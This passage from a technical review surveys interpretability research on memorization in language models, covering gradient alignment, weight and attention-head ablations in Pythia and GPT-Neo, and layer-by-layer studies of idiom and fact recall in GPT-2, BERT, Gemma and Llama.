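Until about step 128, updates from other training data helped with the recited sequences, probably because any English text teaches the model something useful about any other. From step 256 those updates worked against the recited sequences, and did so more strongly until the end of training. This effect came mainly from layers 0 to 3, the lowest quarter of the model's 16. In the same layers, weight decay also worked against recited sequences, but its effect on recollected sequences faded to nearly zero in the second half of training.

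Eichin and colleagues infer from this that other data constantly overwrite what the lower layers have learned about a recited text, so the model has to see the text again to restore it. The weight changes that support a recollected text lie in directions that other updates hardly affect, so a few exposures are enough. This account also explains why sensitivity matters, because the layers where recited text is most vulnerable to change are the ones where other data overwrite what the model has learned about it.

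Other studies have found similar cycles. Leybzon and Kervadec, in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tracked memorized examples through training and found that models kept most of those they had memorized early but forgot many later ones, sometimes memorizing them again. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found a strong recency effect in OLMo-2 13B, an open model. Text from the final phase of training was much easier to extract than text that had appeared more often earlier in training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, explain such forgetting as interference. Almost every training sequence reinforces what the model has learned about general language, but only the text itself reinforces its particular details, and training on other texts weakens them.

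But repetition may partly cause the opposition rather than result from it. Suppose a license notice occurs a thousand times in the training data. Each occurrence moves the weights toward the notice, until updates from all the other data balance this effect. Those other updates must then point away from the notice. A text that occurred only twice could never move the weights far enough to produce this opposition.

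The duplicated controls do not rule this out, because every sequence in both groups has at least six copies, but the recited ones may have far more. A better test would insert comparable texts into the training data different numbers of times and measure the opposition to each. Near-copies complicate the other half of the account, since a memorized text might survive because similar passages keep reinforcing it, not because other updates leave its weights undisturbed. An alignment near zero also does not explain memorization by itself, since the controls have it too.

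### Removing the influential weights

Alignment and sensitivity are descriptive, and Eichin, Du and colleagues note that their framework is not designed to give causal explanations. The later study therefore adds an ablation. Eichin and colleagues summed each weight's influence on the 64 memorized sequences up to a given checkpoint. They ranked the weights by how much they had lowered the loss, set the top fraction to zero in the final model, and counted how many sequences the model could still recite.

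In Pythia-1B, with scores from later in training, about 0.00002 of the weights outside the embeddings (roughly 16,000 of 806 million) were enough to stop recitation completely. That fraction is one-fiftieth of the one Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned in GPT-Neo. The average loss on control text rose by less than 0.1, which means the typical probability of each correct token fell by less than 10%. Scores from only the first 2,000 steps also worked, but required ten times as many weights. The weights that matter for reciting these texts at the end of training could therefore already be identified very early in training.

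The experiment shows that recitation depends on the weights the scores identify. It is weaker evidence that the text is stored there, because the test is stricter for memorized text than for the controls. A memorized sequence counts as lost if any of its 32 tokens is wrong, while the controls are judged by average loss, which can stay low despite many small errors.

Ghosal and colleagues used loss for both and got a less encouraging result. They trained small models on simple children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times each, and then removed the neurons that seemed responsible for the repeated stories. This only partly removed the stories, and it damaged the model more than removing random strings of tokens did. The ablation in Pythia may have interrupted recitation while leaving much of the model's knowledge of the text in place.

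Eichin and colleagues then zeroed whole heads, one at a time, in the three attention layers where the memorized sequences aligned most with one another. Zeroing most heads had little effect, but when head 0 of layer 0 was zeroed, Pythia-1B could reproduce only 5 of the recited sequences and 1 of the recollected ones. The baseline was somewhat fewer than 64 because 10–20% of the sampled sequences had failed the extraction test before any head was zeroed.

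Ablating a single head was also enough to disrupt recitation in the smaller models, similar to what Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. But the loss on control text rose by about 0.25, more than twice as much as in the sparse ablation. Ablating a whole head is much less selective, since each head in Pythia-1B has about 2 million weights. The increase in loss suggests that the model uses the head for all text, perhaps to gather information from earlier tokens, and that recitation depends on it unusually heavily.

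### Why the embeddings and the MLPs drop out

Training changes the input embeddings more than any other part of the model. When Eichin and colleagues included embedding weights in their ranking by update size, these made up most of the selection, but zeroing them harmed control text as quickly as it harmed recitation. They concluded that the large updates are an artifact of training, and restricted the other ablations to weights inside the layers.

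The way embeddings are trained makes this plausible. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) points out that an input embedding changes only when its token occurs. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that the average squared gradient of an output embedding is proportional to its token's frequency. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, which is smaller for rare tokens. If the same holds for input embeddings, a rare token such as a surname gets a large update whenever it appears in any text.

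The simulation may exaggerate this further. If a rare token is missing from the 256 sequences used for the estimate, its estimated gradient size is zero, and Adam divides by only a tiny constant. Ablation is unselective for a simpler reason. Every text that contains a token uses the same embedding, so zeroing part of the embedding for "email" would affect the newsletter notice and every other text that contains the word.

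The second puzzle is that self-alignment is strongest in the MLPs, yet most of the weights that the ablation selects are in attention layers. This is possible because self-alignment adds up all the weights in a group, while the ablation looks for individual weights with extreme scores. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer, so they can contribute the most in total even if no single MLP weight stands out.

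It also ranks weights by their influence on all 64 memorized sequences together, which favors weights that many sequences share. For example, an attention weight that lowers the loss by 1 unit on each sequence scores 64, while an MLP weight that lowers it by 10 units on one sequence and has no effect on the others scores 10, even though the MLP weight is far more important for that one sequence.

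There is some evidence for such sharing. Recited sequences aligned with one another throughout training, so learning one tended to help with the others. Until about step 20,000, most of this alignment came from attention in the lower layers. Attention there may provide a common mechanism for recitation, while the MLPs may hold more of what is specific to each text. Ranking the weights separately for each sequence would test this. If so, more MLP weights should rank near the top, and zeroing those for one sequence should stop the model from reciting it without affecting the others.

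### Larger models

The sparse ablation also worked in the other models Eichin and colleagues tried, the largest of which had 2.8 billion weights. In each model, removing a certain number of weights stopped recitation and left the loss on control text largely unchanged.

In the lower layers, other data and weight decay worked against memorized text less strongly in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay even helped it slightly on average. This fits the finding in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger models forget less. *Memorization Without Overfitting* also found that larger models memorize faster, which the Pythia results contradict.

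The single-head result did not extend to models with 1.4 billion weights or more. Having more heads cannot fully explain this, because Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and one head was enough in Pythia 410M. The attention layers where memorized sequences aligned most with one another were also higher up in the larger models. Eichin and colleagues suggest that these models have several copies of a more refined mechanism. They searched only three attention layers in each model and switched off one head at a time, so they would have missed a mechanism that survives the loss of any one head.

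Removing many heads together does reduce recitation in larger models. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. After they switched off 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B, the model could recite only 2,875 of 20,000 memorized sequences from a 32-token prompt. Pythia 6.9B could recite 3,500 after they switched off 374 heads. Both models became slightly better at predicting the Wikipedia text.

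When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark to choose heads, they got a different set, and removing it also stopped most recitation. They conclude that memorization is spread across many heads. But they selected heads for redundancy, not depth, so their result does not show whether the lower layers keep their special role at this size. Recitation is also easily disrupted, since switching off the same number of heads at random reduced the number of recited sequences to 4,326 in the 2.8B model and 4,751 in the 6.9B model, though it also more than doubled both models' perplexity on the Wikipedia text.

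## Idioms, where lower layers choose the word and upper layers make it probable

Reciting a paragraph takes dozens of predictions, many of which need only ordinary English. With an idiom, one word is enough to test recall. If a model continues "crying over spilt" with "milk", researchers can follow that prediction from layer to layer, knowing in advance which answer counts as recall. Haviv and colleagues did this in October 2022 with two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In all four models, the lower layers moved the word to the top of the ranking of candidate words, and the upper layers then raised its probability.

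### One right word, and only from the whole phrase

Haviv and colleagues chose idioms that have a single correct ending, which only the prompt as a whole reveals, so a correct answer is good evidence of recall. A wrong answer doesn't prove the model hadn't memorized the idiom, since the right word may have ranked a close second. Haviv and colleagues acknowledge that the idioms they labeled non-memorized probably include some memorized ones. This mixing would make the two groups look more alike, so it can't explain the differences they found.

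The conditions also apply to the phrase, not the model, so researchers can test every model on the same phrases. Lists of extractable paragraphs differ between models because each model memorizes different paragraphs.

To build their dataset, IDIOMEM, Haviv and colleagues collected English idioms from three published datasets and the website of Education First, a language-teaching company. They then removed more than half with three filters. The first removed idioms of fewer than four words, which made up 48.5% of the collection, because such short idioms can have many plausible endings. "Break a", for instance, could continue with "window", "promise" or "heart" as easily as with "leg".

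The second filter removed idioms whose last word can be predicted from a fragment of the prompt. Haviv and colleagues gave four language models every fragment of one to four words and dropped an idiom, such as "go back to the drawing board", if at least three of the models could finish it from some fragment. The third filter compared word vectors and removed idioms whose last word closely resembles an earlier one, such as "boys will be boys".

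The filters left 814 idioms with an average length of 4.7 words, including "make a mountain out of a molehill" and "there's no such thing as a free lunch". Some may still be easier than intended. An idiom stayed in even if two of the four models could finish it from a fragment, and one of those four was GPT-2 medium, which Haviv and colleagues later studied. "Think outside the box" passed the filters, although "outside the box" is a common phrase on its own. A model that has learned only the shorter phrase would count as recalling the longer one, and would need less information from earlier words.

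Haviv and colleagues counted an idiom as memorized if the model's top prediction was the first token of the missing word. For BERT, they added a blank and a full stop after the prompt.

| Model | Layers | Weights | Idioms completed | Share of 814 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 345 million | 364 | 45% |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 774 million | 392 | 48% |
| BERT base | 12 | 110 million | 230 | 28% |
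| BERT large | 24 | 340 million | 305 | 37% |

They compared these with the idioms that the model failed to complete and with Wikipedia excerpts of similar length. In every group, they tracked the word that the model finally chose, so the layer profile of a failed idiom shows how the wrong answer formed but not what happened to the right one.

### Candidate promotion and confidence boosting

Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens at every layer to read off the rank and probability of the model's final choice. In GPT-2 large, the word that completes a memorized idiom starts at an average rank of about 3,000, where rank 0 is the top. Its rank falls close to zero over the first 20 of the model's 36 layers, while its probability stays below 0.1. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion.

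In the second phase, confidence boosting, the word already ranks first and its probability climbs steeply. That probability ends above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for the failed idioms and the Wikipedia excerpts. In those two groups, the phases are less pronounced and often have no clear boundary between them.

In this study, "promoting" a word means making it the model's top-ranked prediction, which happens in the earlier layers. Its probability then rises mostly in the upper layers.

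A word can lead the ranking at a very low probability because rank depends only on the order of the scores, while probability depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose that one token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has a score δ points above all the others, and the others are tied. Its probability is then:

p = e^δ / (e^δ + 50,256)

The token has rank 0 as soon as δ, its lead in score, is above zero. With a lead of 5 points, its probability is only 0.3%. A lead of 10 points gives 30%, and a lead of 11.3 points gives 62%. A steady rise in the score can therefore look like a sudden jump in probability. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also found a late burst for unmemorized text, so high confidence alone might explain part of the pattern.

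Memorized endings also start further down the ranking. In GPT-2 medium, the average rank at the first layer is about 6,000 for memorized idioms and 3,000 for the other text. In GPT-2 large, the averages are about 3,000 and 1,500. The correlation between a word's starting rank and its frequency in Wikipedia is weak (−0.22 in GPT-2 medium and −0.18 in GPT-2 large), so the gap is probably not just due to idioms ending in rarer words.

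Haviv and colleagues suggest a different reason. The lowest layers detect local patterns such as common word pairs, which are often enough to predict ordinary text. These patterns don't help predict "milk", which depends on "crying" as well as "spilt". This explanation is plausible, but it relies on readings from the layers where the logit lens is most likely to be poorly calibrated, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions.

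### How many idioms follow the average

An average rank can be misleading, because a few words that start very far down can dominate it. If nine words start at rank 10 and a tenth at rank 50,000, the average is about 5,000, which is far from the rank of any of the ten words.

Haviv and colleagues checked for this by sorting the memorized idioms of GPT-2 medium into seven groups with similar layer profiles. In the largest group, with 55% of the idioms, the words already ranked fairly close to the top at the first layer, so the long climb in the average must come mainly from the other 45%. The difference in starting ranks between memorized and other text also looks much smaller on a logarithmic scale, where moving from rank 6,000 to 3,000 counts as much as moving from 20 to 10.

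Confidence boosting was more consistent. It occurred in all seven groups, and even the group with the lowest final probability ended above 0.5.

A second check supports the same conclusion. Haviv and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish memorized from non-memorized idioms. The test contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
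|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at every layer | 63% | 60% | 73% | 65% |
| Probability at every layer | 85% | 84% | 84% | 78% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 80% | 83% | 78% | 74% |

The ranks, which describe candidate promotion, are fairly weak predictors of whether GPT-2 has memorized an idiom. A linear classifier may make poor use of numbers that range from zero into the thousands, so the ranks could contain more information than these scores suggest. But in GPT-2 large, the final probability alone predicts memorization almost as well as the whole profile, so evidence that the lower layers play a distinctive role in recall must come from something other than the read-outs.

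### Zeroing the MLPs

Haviv and colleagues looked for that support by switching off parts of the MLPs in GPT-2 medium. Using 100 idioms the model had memorized, they intervened in every stretch of one, two or three consecutive layers. Each layer's MLP outputs a weighted sum of 4,096 vectors. In one version of the experiment, they zeroed the ten vectors that contributed most to the sum, and in the other they kept those ten and zeroed the remaining 4,086.

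Removing the 4,086 smaller contributions had a large effect in the lowest layers. The effect dropped steeply over the first 10 of the model's 24 layers and gradually after that, and interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the predicted word. The correct word stayed at the top of the ranking after interventions in layers 11 to 24, but fell by more than 20 places on average after interventions in layers 1 to 10. When Haviv and colleagues intervened in layers 2 to 4 together, it fell by about 60 places.

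The upper layers did affect the model's confidence. Disabling three of the middle or upper layers lowered the word's probability by up to 33%. Intervening in the lower layers lowered it by up to 50%, partly because this often made the model predict a different word.

These results fit the two phases well. If the upper MLPs chose the word, removing their contributions should change it more often. However, the experiment never disabled more than three layers at once, so the remaining upper layers may have compensated. It also did not disable any attention heads, so it provides no direct evidence about those in the upper layers.

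The first layer was by far the most sensitive. Zeroing the 4,086 smaller contributions there changed the prediction for all 100 idioms, and zeroing either set lowered the correct word's rank by more than 6,000 places. Haviv and colleagues conclude that this layer is especially critical for memorized predictions. However, they ran the test only on memorized idioms, not on Wikipedia text, so the layer may be just as critical for other predictions. Menta and colleagues point out in their work on attention that an early disturbance also has more layers in which to grow.

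### Facts follow the pattern until the last two layers

Haviv and colleagues repeated the read-outs in GPT-2 medium on factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". Facts are a less clean test than idioms because a model can often guess them. For example, it could guess that someone called Federico López was probably born in a Spanish-speaking country. The researchers therefore used a collection that leaves out the most guessable questions, and kept only statements that have one listed answer and end with it. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of these correctly and failed on the other 17,069.

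The memorized facts went through the same two phases. The answer first rose through the ranking, and then its probability increased quickly from about layer 16 of 24. The failed facts and the Wikipedia excerpts changed more gradually. In the last two layers, the average probability of the memorized answers fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which did not happen with idioms.

Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the questions. A factual sentence can usually continue in several ways, even if the dataset lists only one answer, and the last layers may spread the probability among them. They examined 100 of the model's predictions by hand, and in 82 cases the top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

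The model itself may also be partly responsible. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a similar drop in the 12-layer GPT-2 small when they asked it for the capitals of 15 countries. In the last layer, most attention heads added frequent tokens such as "and" and "a" to the prediction, and the MLP pushed it toward an average token. When they suppressed both effects, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. They see these effects as a general safeguard against overconfidence, since a model incurs a large loss when it is confidently wrong.

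The two explanations are compatible. When Lv and colleagues put one or more solved examples in the prompt, making it clear that a capital should follow, the final drop was much smaller. Without examples, the model tended to give safe continuations such as "not". An idiom may keep its probability for the same reason, since the prompt leaves little doubt about the next word.

Factual recall also shows that a model does not always settle on a word so early. In GPT-2 small, the name of the country became prominent at layer 9 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it only at layer 10, the second-last layer. The pattern in which lower layers choose the word and upper layers make it more probable therefore describes idioms in the models that Haviv and colleagues tested, but it is a poor summary of how GPT-2 small names a capital.

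### Where the meaning of an idiom appears

Later researchers found that a model arrives at an idiom's meaning even lower in the network. In *Anatomy of an Idiom* (November 2025), Gomes compared the internal vectors of Gemma 2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, for three kinds of sentence: "That was a piece of cake", the altered "That was a slice of cake", and the plain "That was easy".

If the model has registered the idiom, its vector at "cake" should resemble the vector at "easy". By layer 4, counting from 0, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.6, while for the altered versions it stayed below about 0.45. The gap did not widen in higher layers.

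Gomes then looked for the attention heads responsible. He ran the model on the idiom but replaced the connections between heads, one at a time, with their values from an altered sentence. If the similarity to the plain meaning changed by more than a threshold, he kept the connection as part of the mechanism. For "a piece of cake", information moved between the words in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 and 4. Across eight idioms, information occasionally moved between words in higher layers too, but the heads that moved it usually had little effect.

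Some heads played a part in several idioms, and Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads". Head 0 in layer 2 played a part in six of the eight. Each idiom seems to have its own pairing of words within this head, which doesn't respond to idioms as a class. At "bucket", the head's match with "kicked" scored 72, but its match with "missed", from "missed the boat", scored only 10.

The method provides little evidence about the upper layers. Gomes measured similarity at layer 4 or 5, and his search for heads stopped there. He had reason to stop, since the idioms gained nothing further on the altered versions, but his results would miss any later component that uses the meaning to produce a word.

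In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (June 2025), Huang and colleagues connected an idiom's meaning to the model's output by testing Llama 3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, on 245 idioms that also make sense literally. One prompt was "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation such as "old" or "sick" suggests that the man died, while "angry" or "mad" suggests that he kicked an actual bucket. For each idiom, they added up the probabilities of 20 tokens typical of the figurative reading and 20 typical of the literal one.

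They then replaced the output of each attention part and each MLP, at the idiom's words, with its average over all the idiom sentences. In layers 0 to 3, this made the figurative continuations less likely and the literal ones more likely. Replacing attention's output had the largest effect in layer 1, where the figurative total fell by 0.30 and the literal total rose by 0.16. From layer 4 upward, replacing either part's output had almost no effect.

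Oh and colleagues also replaced single heads and listed the 20 that did most to favor the figurative reading over the literal one. Eight were in layer 0, six in layer 1, five in layers 2 to 4, and one in layer 9. When they copied the activity of these heads and the early MLPs from an idiom sentence into its literal paraphrase, the figurative total rose by 0.17 on average. Copying random components changed it by less than 0.01. The effect varied a good deal between idioms, but the early layers were similarly important in three other models, the largest with 8 billion weights.

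Oh and colleagues included the control that the GPT-2 experiment lacked by repeating the replacements on plain sentences such as "He would die because he was so". Replacing the MLP's output in layer 1 harmed these sentences much less than the idioms, while replacing it in layer 0 had a large effect on all the sentences. These results support a special role for the lower layers in reading idioms, but they also strengthen the suspicion that the first MLP in GPT-2 medium matters for all kinds of text.

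The lower layers retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning, and the middle layers help determine whether the model uses it. When an earlier sentence called for the literal meaning, layers 0 and 1 still retrieved the figurative one, but attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the model toward the literal meaning. The literal meaning also reached the output by a more direct route, while the figurative meaning passed largely through the word "because" in the middle layers.

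### Phrases as single units

Idioms may be one case of a more general process in which lower layers combine several tokens into a unit. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) examined two Llama models and found that, in the early layers, the vector at the last token of a long word or name loses information about the separate tokens. The paper suggests that models hold a hidden vocabulary of such units, which might include idioms like "break a leg". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested whether a model could repeat a word of several tokens from a single internal vector. Success rose sharply around layers 3 and 4, peaked at layer 7 and then declined, although the model did not recover 22.6% of the words from any layer.

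In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University designed a module called Engram around this idea. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, they argue that transformers waste their early layers on reassembling names and stock phrases that they could look up instead. Engram stores vectors for short sequences of tokens in a large table, and a gate controls how much of the retrieved vector enters the residual stream. They found that the module improves predictions most when it sits early in the network.

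This is indirect evidence for the lower layers, because it shows where a lookup table is useful, not where an ordinary transformer stores its idioms. It is also unclear how much a model uses the table for idioms. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram modules in blocks 2 and 15. The gates opened widest for rare names and let little through for function words and common phrases. The table also covers at most four tokens at a time, which is too few for a prompt like "make a mountain out of a".

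### Understanding an idiom and completing it

The studies of meaning and the IDIOMEM results both indicate that the lower layers matter. Oh and colleagues connect the two, as others often do, but a model can understand an idiom without being able to complete it.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed and understood idioms. For completion, they used idioms filtered much as in IDIOMEM and asked for the last word. For understanding, they asked the model to choose the correct meaning from five options, and it passed only if it was right three times, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4o completed about 67% of the suitable English idioms. It chose the right meaning for 96.4% of a sample of the idioms it had completed and 90.4% of a sample of those it had failed to complete.

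A model can also memorize an idiom's wording but misinterpret it. Aya-Expanse-32B, an open model, had the correct last word among its five most likely tokens for 80% of the English idioms, but it misinterpreted about 13% of those that Kim and colleagues sampled. Memorizing the wording helps a model interpret an idiom, but it isn't necessary or sufficient. Some idioms are fairly transparent, so a model can interpret painting "a rosy picture" as describing something optimistically without having memorized the phrase.

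Completing an idiom also depends on its exact wording, though understanding it may not. In Gemma 2-2B, the attention head that Gomes studied matched "buckets" or "pail" with "kicked" almost as strongly (66 on average) as it matched "bucket" (72). This tolerance does no harm when a model is interpreting a sentence, but "pail" would be a wrong answer on IDIOMEM.

For the question of depth, the most important difference between the studies of meaning and IDIOMEM is how much of the idiom the model has read. In the studies of meaning, the prompt contains the whole idiom, and Gomes found that nearly all the exchange of information between its words happened at the last one. He suggests that it doesn't happen earlier because "a piece of" might not continue with "cake". IDIOMEM removes that last word, so the model has to retrieve it from the position before. If Gemma prepared "cake" as a candidate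 at "of", Gomes's measure would have missed it, because he tested only what contributes to the meaning once "cake" has appeared.

This may be why the depths differ so much. The figurative meaning is in place after about a fifth of Gemma's layers and a quarter of Llama's, while in GPT-2 large the missing word becomes the top prediction only after more than half of the layers. But the models also differ, so we can't attribute the gap to the tasks alone. So far, the evidence that lower layers choose the last word of an idiom comes from GPT-2 and BERT, and the studies of Gemma and Llama support a related claim about the idiom's meaning.

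## The case for the upper attention layers

Haviv and colleagues left attention intact in their idiom experiments. In January 2025, Menta and colleagues tested attention directly by disabling it in one layer at a time. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, disabling it in any layer from 18 to 24 sharply reduced recitation but barely affected the model's benchmark scores. They concluded that attention in the upper layers is primarily responsible for memorization.

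This evidence has two advantages over the gradient study. It shows what happens when a part of the model stops working, rather than how sensitive the loss is to tiny changes in its weights. It also covers much larger models, with 1.3 to 12 billion weights.

### Cutting off attention in one layer

Menta and colleagues replace a layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, an intervention they call short-circuiting. Each token then attends only to itself, but the layer still applies its value and output matrices, and its MLP still runs.

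If someone short-circuits layer 20 while the model reads "crying over spilt", the vector at "spilt" keeps what the first 19 layers copied there from "crying" and lacks only what layer 20 would have added. If recitation then fails, layer 20 must have been moving something between positions that the other layers could not replace.

Menta and colleagues tested two GPT-Neo models (1.3B and 2.7B) and four Pythia models (1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B), with 15,000 memorized samples for each family. They made one altered version of the model for every layer, and ran each version on the memorized samples and on five benchmarks:

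| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | answer elementary science questions |
| PIQA | choose the better solution to an everyday physical problem |
| HellaSwag | choose the most plausible continuation of a passage |
| LAMBADA | predict the last word of a passage |
| Wikitext | predict the text of Wikipedia articles |

### Results in GPT-Neo and Pythia

The effect depended strongly on depth. Short-circuiting an early layer eliminated almost all recitation, but it also reduced benchmark accuracy to random guessing. The model produced strings such as "And And And" when given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With a later layer short-circuited, it still wrote coherent, plausible continuations, and its predictions of Wikipedia text were only slightly worse. Some altered versions of GPT-Neo 2.7B did better than the original on LAMBADA.

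Short-circuiting did less harm on ARC-Easy and PIQA, which Menta and colleagues class as reasoning tasks, than on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which they class as language understanding. Short-circuiting many of the layers had almost no effect on the reasoning tasks. Menta and colleagues suggest that these layers "contribute almost exclusively to memorization".

The Pythia models showed the same pattern, but the larger ones kept more of their recitation when a layer lost its attention. This may be partly because a single layer is a smaller part of a deeper network, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B both have 32 layers. Larger models may also have more duplication between layers, so that other layers can make up for the lost attention.

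Menta and colleagues suspected that short-circuiting several layers together would reduce recitation further. In their appendix, they plot runs in which they short-circuited a quarter of the layers at once in all six models. But they draw no conclusions from these runs in the main text and leave the question to future work, so the case for the upper layers depends on the single-layer results.

### What the theorems show

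Menta and colleagues support their experiments with theorems that bound the difference between a layer's output with and without the intervention. The reasoning behind such bounds has two steps, shown here in simplified notation. First, the change at the short-circuited layer l depends on how far the usual attention matrix A is from the identity:

‖Δₗ‖ ≤ ‖A − I‖ · ‖V‖

Here V contains the value vectors after the output matrix has acted on them. Second, each layer above can amplify the change by at most some factor 1 + cₖ, so by the last layer, L, the change is at most:

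‖Δ_L‖ ≤ ‖Δₗ‖ · (1 + cₗ₊₁) · (1 + cₗ₊₂) · … · (1 + c_L)

The product has more factors for earlier layers, where l is smaller. If every factor were 1.1 in a 24-layer model, a disturbance in layer 1 could grow about ninefold by the output, while one in layer 20 could grow by less than 50%. This helps explain why early interventions can wreck the whole model.

The bounds are weaker evidence about memorization. They give only the largest possible change, so they do not prove that an early disturbance grows. More importantly, they do not depend on whether a text was in the training data, so the same inequality holds for the Washington newsletter notice and for a sentence that nobody has written before. The theorems can explain why a late intervention leaves ordinary text mostly intact, but not why it disrupts memorized text, and the evidence for that disruption is entirely experimental.

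### The effect of a single wrong token

A late intervention might also disrupt recitation simply because recitation is easy to disrupt. Menta and colleagues asked GPT-Neo for 50 tokens, and a single wrong token fails the exact-match test. Suppose a disturbance gives each token a 2% chance of being wrong. The model would then complete only 36% of the continuations perfectly (0.98⁵⁰), even though it would still get 98% of the tokens right on average.

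Token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's token matches the original, is meant to detect such near misses. But the model continues from its own output, so one error can make all the later tokens wrong too. In the example above, token accuracy would be 98% if the model recovered after every error, and about 62% if every token after the first error were also wrong. A model that adds one extra word and then reproduces the rest perfectly would also score badly, because each later token is one position too late.

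Their third measure avoids this problem. Completion entropy adds up the model's uncertainty over the continuation:

CE = −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. The model reads the true text up to each position, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. Memorized samples normally have much lower entropy than others. Menta and colleagues report that short-circuiting the upper layers substantially weakened memorization on all three measures, which suggests that the model became less certain across the continuation, not just at one point. However, entropy doesn't show whether the correct token is still the most probable one. Counting how often the model's top prediction is right when it is given the true text would be more informative.

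Work on removing attention heads gives another reason to think the effect is more than fragility. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the score gap between the model's top two candidates for each token. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap was 8.79 for memorized text and 2.01 for other text. At these gaps, the top token is about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up in memorized text, but only about 7 times as likely in other text. A general disturbance should therefore change a smaller share of predictions in memorized text.

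Removing the heads that the model could spare on ordinary text reduced the gap for memorized text to 3.60, but the gap for other text only to 1.86. Part of this difference is expected, because the heads were chosen for having little effect on ordinary text. Still, the result shows that removing attention heads can weaken predictions of memorized text far more than predictions of other text.

Attention also behaved differently on memorized text. In the intact model, heads put more than 95% of their attention on a single position 1.4 times as often for memorized text as for other text, and the heads that did so more often attended to the same position. Many heads therefore seem to contribute to recitation together, but these results do not single out the upper layers.

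### How much the benchmarks can detect

The claim that upper attention is needed selectively also depends on the benchmarks detecting any other damage, and they may miss it. When Menta and colleagues short-circuited the first layer of GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model sometimes scored well on a benchmark even though it could no longer write a coherent sentence.

This is possible because the tests never require the model to write anything. Menta and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard program that scores multiple-choice tasks such as HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The intact GPT-Neo 1.3B also gets less than 40% of HellaSwag questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so its score can fall by less than 15 percentage points before it reaches chance.

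Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that which layers seem important can depend on how a model is tested. They removed layers from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two newer open models, and tested them on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Only the first few layers seemed important when they compared the likelihoods of the answer options, but removing middle and upper layers also caused large drops in accuracy when the models had to write out their answers.

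Attention in the upper layers can matter for reasoning too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, removing any one of certain heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from unchanged PIQA and ARC-Easy scores that a layer serves almost exclusively for memorization. This doesn't refute the GPT-Neo result, since the models differ and GPT-Neo 1.3B is too weak to solve many GSM8K problems.

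Menta and colleagues can reply that they went beyond multiple-choice tests and found that their altered models still wrote coherent text and predicted Wikipedia articles nearly as well as before. Together, these checks rule out a general collapse, but not the loss of a more specific ability.

### Selective need and storage

Even if the benchmarks had detected every other kind of damage, the experiment would show that recitation needs upper attention more than other tasks do, but not that the text is stored there. Early attention is just as necessary for recitation, but nearly every other task also fails without it.

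A layer that only passes on stored text could produce the same result as a layer that contains it. Suppose that lower layers recognize the newsletter notice at the word "email", an MLP in a middle layer retrieves part of the continuation at that position, and an upper attention head carries it to the end of the prompt. Short-circuiting the upper layer would stop the recitation but leave the stored text intact. This is a serious possibility because the intervention stops information from moving between positions while leaving the value matrices, the output matrices and the MLPs in place.

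An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that upper layers bring in information from earlier positions. While a Pythia model was reciting, they replaced its vector for one prompt token at one layer with a vector from an unrelated text, and checked whether the next memorized token changed. Only some memorized tokens depended on the prompt. Those that did still depended on one prompt token, on average, at the middle layers. A change at that depth can affect the prediction only through attention in higher layers, except when the model is predicting the first token of the continuation.

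Models also move information this way in tasks other than recitation. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studied how a model repeats a name from its prompt. Blocking attention to the name in any eight consecutive layers in the first half of the network caused few errors, but blocking it in the second half often made the model fail. Memorized text often repeats names and phrases from the prompt, so short-circuiting an upper layer might stop recitation by preventing the model from copying them.

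The LAMBADA results partly count against this explanation. The missing word in LAMBADA usually appears earlier in the passage, so a model that could no longer copy should do worse, but some altered versions of GPT-Neo 2.7B did better.

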